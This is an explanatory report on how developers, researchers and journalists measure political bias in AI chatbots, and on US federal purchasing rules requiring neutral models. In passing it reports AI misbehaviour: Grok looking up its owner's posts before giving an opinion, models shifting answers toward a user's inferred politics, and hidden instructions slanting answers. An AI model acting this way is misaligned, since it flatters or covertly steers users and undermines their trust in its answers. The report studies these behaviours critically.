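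The estimate also depends on the score at which an answer counts as showing "signs" of bias. Since even the reference answers scored above zero, a cut-off just above zero would have flagged answers OpenAI considers exemplary, while a high one would have missed mild slant. The choice of grader also matters, because if GPT-5 thinking classifies a loaded term as ordinary English, it will not count the term as bias in any answer.

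These tests miss some kinds of slant entirely. OpenAI left out behaviour tied to web search, although its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) presents search as a way to give people stronger answers on elections and breaking news. The choice of sources can slant an answer, as it apparently did when Grok recommended candidates. A grader that scores real answers one at a time also cannot tell whether a user on the other side would have received a better one.

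An outside study that used a different standard got a very different result. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that four chatbots' election answers in the study failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. That figure combines three faults and covers only hard news questions, so it does not refute OpenAI's estimate. Neither figure measures how often ordinary political answers are slanted.

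### Anthropic's matched requests

Anthropic's test compares answers to 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as writing a persuasive essay, evaluating evidence, giving an opinion or telling a funny story. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the page that accompanies the published data, describes the tasks as common ways people might ask Claude for help.

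Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair on three measures. Even-handedness requires helpful answers to both prompts, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The "opposing perspectives" measure counts answers that acknowledge the other side, for example with a sentence beginning "however". The third counts refusals. The table gives the results from November 2025. Where Anthropic gives only a model's rank, the table shows the limit that the rank implies.

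| Model | System prompt in the test | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 97% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Grok 4 | yes | 96% | 34% | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | yes | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | no | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | yes | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic treats the top four models as equally even-handed. GPT-5's lower score is harder to interpret because the test conditions differed. GPT-5 ran with little reasoning and no system prompt, while both Claude models had Anthropic's even-handedness instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. But Gemini came first without a system prompt, so the missing prompt cannot fully explain GPT-5's score unless GPT-5 depends on a system prompt more than Gemini does.

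Newer Claude models have scored as well or better. Opus 4.7 reached 95% and Sonnet 4.6 reached 96% in April 2026. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain came mainly from fairer handling of requests to persuade the user of a political position or to write funny stories that argue for one. On its 2026 election page, OpenAI says it still uses its own test but gives no new scores.

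With results this close to 100%, Anthropic's test has little room to distinguish good models from better ones. A high score also depends on the test. Opus 4.7 scored only 50.8% on the stricter comparison of tone by Phan and colleagues, described earlier, even with Anthropic's instructions in place. Anthropic had warned in 2025 that other measures of bias might produce quite different results.

### Grading one pair

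Anthropic illustrates its method with Democratic and Republican healthcare policies, but the same steps apply to rent caps. Suppose one user asks for a persuasive essay for rent caps and another asks for one against them. The first user gets three full paragraphs that cite two studies and mention no drawbacks. The second gets an opening line, "Although caps protect many tenants", followed by five short bullet points without sources.

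The grader would record no refusals, since the model wrote both essays. It would count one essay as acknowledging the other side. The pair would fail on even-handedness because the essays differ so much in depth and evidence. If the model rewrote the second essay as three paragraphs with two studies of similar quality, the pair would probably pass. None of the three measures covers accuracy, so the result would be the same if both essays misreported their studies.

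The opposing-perspectives score is an average over all answers, so it doesn't show whether a model treats both sides equally. A model that added a caveat to every conservative essay and to no liberal one would score 50%, higher than any of the six models in the table. More caveats are also not always better for users, who may not want the other side's case in a persuasive essay they asked for.

The second answer might instead say only that rent control is complicated and people disagree about it. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs like this when Anthropic used it as a second grader on 250 prompts, according to the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, even though the answer only sounded helpful and neutral and did not do what the user had asked. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which one side got a clearer and better-supported argument. Claude failed both kinds of pair. The two graders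 differed most over Llama 4, so its score of 66% depends partly on how much weight a grader gives to substance over a neutral tone.

### When models grade models

OpenAI wrote the rules, questions and reference answers for its test. GPT-5 thinking, one of the two models with the best results, graded OpenAI's models, including itself. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 also graded itself. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi complains more broadly that most of that model's system card is Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision.

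A grader can favour its maker unintentionally. If Anthropic trains Claude to treat a certain style of answer as fair, a Claude grader will probably score that style highly. A developer that uses the test to guide training can also raise its score by training the model to give answers the grader scores highly. OpenAI writes that it wanted an evaluation it could use to "test and train" its models.

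Anthropic's best reply is that its grader, Sonnet 4.5, did not rank Claude first, and that the grader's verdicts mostly matched those of a competitor's model, GPT-5. On even-handedness, the two models gave the same verdict on 92% of the pairs they both graded. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

Much of the 92% agreement could arise by chance, because most pairs pass. The six models' average score was about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). On that rough assumption, Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance used earlier for moderation, would be about 0.56, which is moderate. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, because two models trained on similar web pages and feedback from similar raters could treat the same words as neutral.

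Anthropic also correlated the two graders' overall scores for each model. The correlation was 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing perspectives and 0.82 for refusals. If each model counts as one point, these correlations come from only six points, and a single outlier such as Llama 4 can greatly affect them.

Publishing the test materials is a stronger safeguard than adding another grader. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so a critic can replace the grader with a panel of Republicans and Democrats and see whether the results change. OpenAI's post contains only sample questions and a shortened version of the grader's instructions, too little for an outsider to repeat the test. Both companies have also consulted outsiders. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) mentions feedback sessions with groups across the political spectrum, and in April 2026 Anthropic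 was working with three organisations, including The Future of Free Speech, on a wider review of how its models handle free expression.

Outside researchers can also write their own tests of a company's rules. *SpecEval* (2025) turned the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 prompts and tested 16 models. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. Outside testing removes the company from the process, but *SpecEval* still used models to grade the answers, as the companies' own tests do.

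### Who defines the standard and the sides

Using independent graders would still leave open what they should look for. OpenAI checked its grader against reference answers that reflect the company's own idea of objectivity. If the reference answer on rent caps gave two-thirds of its space to economists' doubts, a grader tuned to agree with it might mark an answer that divides the space equally as too favourable to caps. The same answer might have looked fair if the reference answer had been based on public opinion instead.

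Every test needs a standard, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the principle behind its own. The principle is clear in easy cases, since almost nobody will object when a chatbot condemns slavery. It is harder to apply when both sides believe a basic right is at stake, as with abortion. Deciding that a chatbot should describe the views on abortion, as it would for euthanasia, and not take a stance, as it would on slavery, is a moral judgement, even if most people would consider it a sensible one.

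Anthropic's method doesn't need an ideal answer, but someone still has to choose the two sides. The pairs mostly follow current American politics, and each pair excludes any third position. For example, a test that pairs rent caps with free markets leaves out people who want the city to build public housing instead. A model could treat the two positions identically and never mention public housing. Anthropic also counts every topic equally, but suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public.

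Using the main parties' positions is defensible for American users, who will often meet the arguments in that form. It is less suitable for users in Switzerland or India, where the disputes and parties differ. Anthropic says it did not assess international politics. OpenAI also started with US English, though it reports early signs that the same five kinds of bias appear in other regions. That would mean the categories are useful elsewhere, but it would not show that the models are equally objective there.

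### Equal essays and unequal choices

A model can write equally good essays for both sides of an issue and still lean one way when it chooses what to recommend. If a user asks for five policies to make housing cheaper, the model must choose which five to include and which to put first. Rozado found a left lean in policy recommendations of this kind, and a test that compares essays requested for each side would not detect it.

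In July 2025, Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's posts when a user asked for its own opinion. Four months later, it scored 96% on Anthropic's test. xAI had changed Grok's instructions in between, so the behaviour may have stopped. But the score is poor evidence of that, because a model can argue both sides well on request and still consult its owner's views when asked for its own.

Anthropic's test does include requests for opinions, such as whether the model would support a policy, but the even-handedness measure still compares the depth and evidence of the two answers, not their positions. A model that supported rent caps in one answer and opposed their repeal in the other could pass if its reasons were equally careful in both.

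Both companies could reply that such choices should seldom arise because their models are supposed to avoid taking sides. A model can do this when asked directly about abortion by describing the debate. It is harder in everyday tasks like summarising a long report in three sentences, because the model has to leave most of the material out. A test could give a model the same mixed evidence to summarise many times and count how often each side's findings appear in the summaries.

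## Outside audits of leading chatbots

Researchers and journalists have independently tested chatbots' politics, and their headline findings seem to contradict each other. Between May 2025 and November 2026, one group found that nearly every model leaned left, another that most models sat near the middle, and a third that the slant changed with the user. The groups tested different models on different tasks, and they also had different ideas of what a neutral answer would look like.

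### What ordinary Americans see

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had 10,007 Americans judge chatbot answers for bias. They put 30 questions, such as whether to keep the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies, then showed the raters pairs of answers without naming the models. Raters said whether one answer, both or neither was biased, and in which direction. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a total of 180,126 judgements.

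*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that raters saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven, so conservative suspicion of Silicon Valley can't explain the whole result. Raters saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times Google's, and the second strongest in those of Elon Musk's xAI.

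Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives scores for two of the models, where negative numbers mean a Democratic lean. OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17, leaning Democratic on 27 topics and neither way on three. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, leaning Democratic on six topics, Republican on three and neither way on 21.

The death penalty answers suggest what raters were reacting to. An Alibaba model wrote that abolition "promotes fairness" and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and raters placed its answer on the left. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided, and raters considered its answer neutral.

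The team also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers contained more words like "complex" and "balance", and raters found them less slanted and better. The perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. But the raters may partly have been rewarding answers for sounding balanced. GPT-5 made that mistake as a grader in Anthropic's test, when it passed answers that sounded neutral but said little.

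In a rerun in late summer 2025, Grok had the strongest left slant of the major models. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that even Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models. Democratic, Republican and independent raters all gave their highest quality marks to answers they considered unslanted. AI graders often disagreed with the human raters about slant, which is a reason for caution about the companies' own scores.

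Hall acknowledges that a correct answer can look slanted and a wrong one can look neutral. The team mostly chose topics that depend on values, but the list included tariffs, whose effects economists can measure. Raters also had two answers to compare, which makes a slant easier to notice. A user who sees only the Alibaba answer has no second answer to show her that it leaves out deterrence.

### Thirty questions in thirty words

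In June 2026, the *Washington Post* asked six newer models this group's questions. It counted how many answers contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both kinds. The table gives the results reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
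| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers. GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, and gave a purely right-leaning answer only once. Grok gave more purely right-leaning answers than any other model, but its purely left-leaning answers outnumbered them. With 30 questions, each answer counts for 3.3 percentage points, so the gap between Claude and Grok is a single answer.

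Arya's result is surprising because the same chatbot scored at the far right on a political quiz in the test Brookings described. Its makers may have changed it between the two tests, but an unchanged model can also produce different results on a quiz and in a short written answer.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI replied that they build their chatbots not to favour a side, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. The discussion forum LessWrong carried a more detailed objection, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* The *Post* had limited answers to 30 words and asked for ninth-grade English. Few people could explain both sides of the debate over single-payer healthcare in 30 words, and most users don't set such a limit. The LessWrong author reran the test under the *Post*'s conditions, got similar results,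 and then relaxed the conditions one after another.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, only left | Claude Opus 4.8, only left |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No added instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also excluded | 15.8% | 0% |

One of the deleted instructions, "Do not give the essay a title", seemed to matter more than the reading level, perhaps because the word "essay" prompts a one-sided argument. The difference was within the margin of error, however.

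For the last row, the author kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed, for example, a question about using the US military to conquer territory for resources. Gemini was the only model in the *Post*'s test to offer an argument for conquest, which made it more balanced on the *Post*'s measure. But if most Republicans also oppose conquest, a model that argues only against it isn't taking a party's side.

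The rerun casts more doubt on the 80% figure than on the finding of a lean. When the author applied a stricter standard to the answers behind the last row, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, although 81.1% included arguments from both sides. Among Claude's answers, 29.5% showed such a preference. Two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, scored the answers, and the author checked samples by hand.

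### Six models and a Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these audits by number of texts, tested six models in Swedish before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. The study used 107 political issues, most of them from popular online quizzes that match voters with parties. It combined each issue with 77 writing tasks adapted from real users' requests, such as a policy brief, a speech or a LinkedIn post. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, for a total of 148,302 requests across the six models.

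Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text as a refusal or placed it on a five-step scale from entirely for the proposal to entirely against it. The researchers converted the five steps to scores from +2 to −2 and averaged them for each issue. On neutral requests, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 issues, far more than any other model. Grok wrote mostly one-sided support on 50 issues, and DeepSeek did so on 38.

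Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender.

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and school staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow deportation of people with dual citizenship | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
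| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

In the last two rows, the other five models supported both a third legal gender and repealing the law on changing legal gender, even though the repeal is a conservative demand. This is probably because they tended to argue for whatever the request proposed. The paper's English example of a "neutral" request is an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which is worded to elicit support. No model wrote mostly against any proposal in the neutral version. The gap between Grok and the others is still informative because every model received the same requests, but a score of +0.79 on its own is little evidence of a model's politics.

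The claim that the models sit in the middle should also be treated with caution. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says they often end up "somewhere towards the middle of the Swedish political landscape". All six were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, and Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant.

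The scoring method may explain part of this. The quizzes give each party a position of −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each issue, never zero. A model that wrote balanced text on every issue would score zero throughout. That is one point from a mild position and two from a strong one on either side, so the model would look closest to the party with the mildest positions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, which tested 66 models on Swiss voting material, acknowledges a related problem: its measure may slightly inflate agreement with centrist parties because their politicians give moderate answers.

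Two people were due to check a sample of 540 of Gemini's classifications but had not finished when the draft appeared. In neighbouring Denmark, researchers had models take positions on statements from candidate quizzes rather than write texts. The University of Copenhagen reported the results under a much harsher headline, *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026).

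### The same questions from 160 accounts

None of these audits tested the chatbot as regular users encounter it, with a memory of earlier conversations. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested ChatGPT this way in the last four days before the 2026 US midterm elections. According to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all with competitive Senate races, installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts. One question was "How have the tariffs affected the country?" Another gave the cost of living as the user's main concern and asked whom to vote for.

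The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers compared the two answers without memory to see how much they differed anyway. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They were not told whether memory was on.

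Answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did. That is roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, equivalent to one answer in ten moving by a single point. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Participants had told the researchers their party, but the researchers did not tell ChatGPT, which would have had to infer it from earlier conversations.

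These effects are small, and an audit that averaged over all users could miss them, because shifts towards the Democrats for some users would cancel shifts towards the Republicans for others. Only two of 576 answers to questions asking for advice on how to vote openly gave it. The slant seems to lie in what the answers emphasise. In an early account, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, Tameez (2026) mentioned differences in citations of government websites, but the centre's own post eight days later reported no substantial difference in sources or tone. The centre calls its analysis preliminary.

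The audit measured the effect of memory and did not test whether ChatGPT leans left or right overall. Even with memory off, a model can often still access a user's full name and approximate location, so the user isn't anonymous.

A model may also infer the politics of a user who hasn't stated them. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left on three questionnaires by default, but moved right of centre when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The study concludes that audits partly measure what a model infers about the person running them. The models moved about eight times as far to the right as to the left, which fits that conclusion, but a model that starts on the left also has less room to move further left.

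### Why Grok comes out on both sides

Grok's results are the hardest to reconcile. American raters placed it furthest left in 2025, and the *Post* found that it leaned left on balance. But Grok's biased answers mostly tilted right in Forum AI's May 2026 test, which also produced the 90% failure rate on election questions mentioned earlier. In the same test, the biased answers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tilted left (The Star, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 2026). Grok was also to the right of its rivals in the Swedish texts.

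Some of the change is probably real, since xAI has repeatedly rewritten Grok's instructions and the 2025 raters saw earlier versions. But the *Post* and the Swedish researchers both tested Grok 4.3, only weeks apart, and their results are compatible. The *Post* counted arguments as left or right by American standards, while the most striking Swedish result compares Grok with other models. A model can lean left overall and still be the most right-leaning of six. In the *Post*'s test, Grok also gave the most answers that were purely right-leaning.

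What counts as neutral also depends on the country. A model that defends public health insurance is taking the Democrats' side in the United States, but in Sweden it would be defending the existing system. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an earlier American study with similar writing tasks found that all the models it tested were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

The task matters at least as much. OpenAI's models gave mostly one-sided answers when limited to 30 words and mostly balanced ones when writing essays and posts in Swedish, although the two audits may not have used the same model version. Tam objects that forced-choice tests leave no room for balance, and the same objection applies to a strict word limit.

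### One answer under three definitions

Even with the same model, country and task, auditors can disagree about what they are looking for. Suppose the tenant asks whether her city should cap rents and gets this answer:

"Caps protect tenants from sudden increases, but they can discourage new building. A cap tied to inflation, with new buildings exempt, is a sensible compromise."

| Meaning of "neutral" | What the grader checks | Result |
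|---|---|---|
| Both sides | The answer includes an argument from each side | Pass |
| The centre | Its position lies midway between the two sides | Pass, if one side wants a rent freeze and the other no limits |
| No opinion | It does not recommend a policy | Fail |

The *Post* would have classified this answer as "both". Under OpenAI's Model Spec, it would probably be wrong to take a stance if the model treated rent caps as a question of values. On the Swedish scale, with the proposal worded as "the city should cap rents", the answer would count as "mostly pro" and score +1, because the compromise it favours still caps rents.

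If the second sentence instead read "On balance, the city should reject caps", the answer would pass only the first test. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern under the stricter scoring, but with the opposite preference. If the answer stopped after its first sentence, it would pass the first and third tests, but the tenant might find it less useful.

Average scores can also hide one-sided answers. A model that argued passionately for the left on half the issues and for the right on the other half would average out at the centre. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that a score near zero can arise this way, and their separate count of neutral texts helps to distinguish such a model from a balanced one.

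*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines a neutral answer as one that people on both sides approve of about equally. In its study, 7,434 people made 208,152 evaluations of 1,600 answers to questions from Reddit users. Except for Grok, every model's default answers got more approval from liberals than from conservatives. Answers to emotionally charged questions got lower approval than answers to neutral questions on the same issues.

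With this measure, a researcher doesn't have to decide where the centre is or which arguments belong to which side. It would also detect an answer that covers both sides but treats one with contempt. Its weakness, which Hall concedes about his own study, is that if many voters are wrong about a fact, a correct answer will win lopsided approval. A developer who trained for balanced approval would then have a reason to make that answer less clear. The measure would work well for the tenant's question of whether her city should favour current renters over future ones, but badly for whether a particular cap reduced building.

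### From a slant to its cause

Most of the American audits found a left lean, across several definitions and with both human and AI judges, so one bad test is unlikely to be the whole explanation. None of the audits shows that safety policy caused the lean. They tested finished models, which are shaped by training data, alignment training and any hidden instructions, and did not vary the policy while keeping the rest the same. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told Fox Business that they aimed to measure how users perceive the models, "not assess the motivations of AI companies".

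The neutrality prompt did vary an instruction, and the result shows that an instruction can reduce perceived slant, but not that an instruction caused the slant in the first place.

The LessWrong post suggests several causes, only some of which are policies. Models defer to expert institutions, and their training text comes from many countries where public healthcare is uncontroversial. Developers are younger and more liberal than the American public, so they may consider an answer moderate when most voters would place it on the left. The American right has also moved on issues such as tariffs, so a model's position on the scale could shift left even if its answers stayed the same.

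The post's most interesting suggestion is that safety training could teach a model to "flinch" at mainstream conservative positions. Developers train models hard to avoid bigotry, and the bigotry easiest to recognise in web text is often mixed with ordinary praise for Republican politicians, so a model might learn to avoid both. Normalisation would then be a side effect of a rule that few people oppose. The post reports no experiment on this, but a developer could test it by training two copies of a model, one with the anti-bigotry examples and one without, and giving both the same audit.

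Grok gave a purely right-leaning answer on trans rights, and The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention because the answer matched Musk's public position. That is possible, given xAI's record, but a single answer could also reflect the posts on X that Grok learned from or looked up. To tell which, outsiders would need to rerun the question with and without the relevant instruction, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did for "Explain this post".

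Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, quotes Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan, who wants companies to state their "current value systems" so that users know what they are using. Such a statement would give auditors a policy to test, although they would still have to find out whether the policy produced the chatbot's answers. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, reports that an MIT team studying what chatbots tell voters considers it too early to draw definite conclusions about systemic bias.

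## Government definitions of neutrality: US federal purchasing rules

Budak wants companies to state the values built into their models, and US purchasing rules now require something similar from companies that sell to the government. Since December 2025, federal agencies buying a language model have had to ask the seller for documents on how the model works and what it is for. The requirement comes from Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025 and the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025).

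### Two principles and one named ideology

Under the order, agency heads may buy only models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them.

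DEI is the only ideology the order names. The opening section defines it broadly, to include distorting facts about race or sex, discriminating on either ground, and manipulating how races and sexes appear in a model's outputs. The definition also includes the use of concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Distorting a fact is an error whichever side it helps, but classing "systemic racism" as part of a dogma takes a position on whether institutions disadvantage racial minorities, which researchers study and the parties dispute.

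The order gives three examples of the problem: Gemini's images of Vikings and popes, a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races, and a model that opposed "misgendering" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. All three are complaints about left-wing slant. Rozenshtein (2025), in *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, points out that the order does not mention Grok, which had recently been calling itself "MechaHitler".

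The order applies only to models that agencies buy, and it states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. It applies when a housing official asks about rent caps using a chatbot her agency bought, but not when a tenant asks ChatGPT the same question at home.

### Why disclosure can count as compliance

The order is less restrictive than its title suggests because it exempts judgments that users prompt or can readily find. Suppose a company sells a housing agency a chatbot with a hidden instruction to present rent caps as harmful. The exception doesn't cover this, because the company has intentionally encoded a contested judgment and the officials who use the chatbot don't know it. The exception would apply if the chatbot's opening screen stated the instruction, or if an official asked for the case against caps. The same would be true of an instruction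 to present caps as beneficial.

The exception therefore favours neither view of rent caps. It targets secrecy, one of the four conditions for viewpoint normalisation. The order also directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to let vendors meet this requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents.

But the exception applies only to the sentence about encoding judgments, not to the sentence before it, which bars manipulating responses in favour of dogmas "such as DEI". A vendor that openly instructed its model to promote diversity might therefore comply with the later sentence but break the earlier one. Openly instructing the model to oppose diversity programmes would carry less risk, because the order does not name that position as a dogma.

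The word "intentionally" also limits the rule by excluding slants that a model picks up from its training data, such as those that Ceron and colleagues traced to left-leaning documents. Disclosure may not reveal an intentional slant either. X published the line that tilted Grok's explanations of abortion posts, but the line doesn't mention abortion, and it took an experiment to find the effect.

### What vendors must hand over

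OMB issued its instructions to agencies on 11 December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo sets out two levels of disclosure.

| Every purchase | Where the agency decides it needs more |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | System prompts, especially on disputed or uncertain questions |
| Model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test scores | Types of output that filters restrict |
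| Guides for users | Results and methods of bias tests, such as paired political prompts |
| A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles | Changes made to comply with the rules of any other government |

The last item would cover changes made for China's content rules, European law or Californian law. The memo adds that agencies may want more documents for chatbots that serve the public.

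The system prompt is the most likely place to find a political instruction, but agencies don't have to request it. An agency that asks only for the required minimum could buy the housing chatbot without learning about its instruction on rent caps. Even if the purchasing office receives the prompt, the officials who use the chatbot may never see it, and the order's exception depends on what is accessible to the user.

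Vought also requires agencies to give their staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. Staff can catch a blatant case, like Grok's comments on South Africa, but they are less likely to notice when an answer omits one side's evidence.

Agencies must write the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. The memo advises them to make the disclosure terms a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor has a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then ends the contract, the vendor pays the cost of removing the system. The memo does not specify a test or a passing score, and it repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

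### From the memo to actual contracts

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, on 8 May. It covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function, and requires vendors to submit a plan for testing and reducing bias. Contracts must also provide for independent tests, such as comparing answers to paired prompts and checking whether a model's behaviour changes over time. For now, the letter exempts management and operating contracts, which the department uses to run most of its national laboratories, because the policy is difficult to apply to research.

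The letter defines bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes" and links it to the government's duty to serve all citizens equitably. A vendor following the letter might test whether a model treats Black and white applicants differently. Such a test is compatible with the order, which also condemns racial discrimination. But explaining any difference in the results could involve concepts that the order lists under DEI.

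The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many other agencies use, took longer to settle its terms. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March. It was stricter than the order because it banned intentionally encoded ideological judgments without an exception for those that users prompt or can readily find. A vendor that disclosed its instruction on rent caps would still have broken the rule. The draft also barred a system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies, though it did not require the vendor to retrain the model.

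The June draft dropped that bar and the reference to DEI. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) points out that the draft was nevertheless stricter on neutrality. Vendors had to "ensure" compliance instead of making "commercial efforts" to comply, and the ban now listed the ways a slant might be introduced, including through the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

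GSA received more than 75 comments on this version and then removed most of the neutrality language. It issued the resulting policy at the end of September (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | "commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | ensure both | "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
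| Ideology named | DEI | none | none |
| Ban on encoding ideological judgments | yes | yes, with a list of methods | removed |
| Government's own tests | yes, with no duty to disclose them | yes, disclosed only if GSA acts against a vendor for bias | yes, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | reasonable costs | capped by the contracting officer | at most 25% of the affected order |

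The October clause also allows the government to suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. Vendors have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias.

The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add it to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, on 6 November. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, so it still has to go through formal rulemaking and could change again.

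About three weeks after GSA cut most of the neutrality language from its standard clause, the Pentagon gave its buyers standard language for enforcing neutrality. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that a memo of 20 October made compliance with the order and M-26-04 mandatory and supplied three templates for applying the principles. Military departments can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

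These terms are too new to have an enforcement record that shows how agencies interpret them. Harper mentions no vendor that has lost a contract over the principles.

### The case for refusing slanted tools

Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump's case for the order: "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models." The order itself argues more carefully that because people increasingly rely on AI to learn and find information, the government has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda.

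This argument applies regardless of one's view of DEI. An official summarising public comments on a housing rule needs a tool that represents landlords and tenants fairly. If its summaries subtly favour one group, that bias can affect a government decision without anyone having voted for it. A progressive would have the same reason to object if an agency bought a chatbot that searched Elon Musk's posts before answering.

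Rozenshtein defends what he calls "weak" neutrality, meaning that a model avoids taking firm, unsolicited stances on contested issues unless it makes clear that it is doing so. He argues that a model can meet this standard even though none can be completely neutral, because every choice of data and feedback embeds some values. He considers it reasonable for a government to prefer such a model, but calls the order's reference to DEI "gratuitous".

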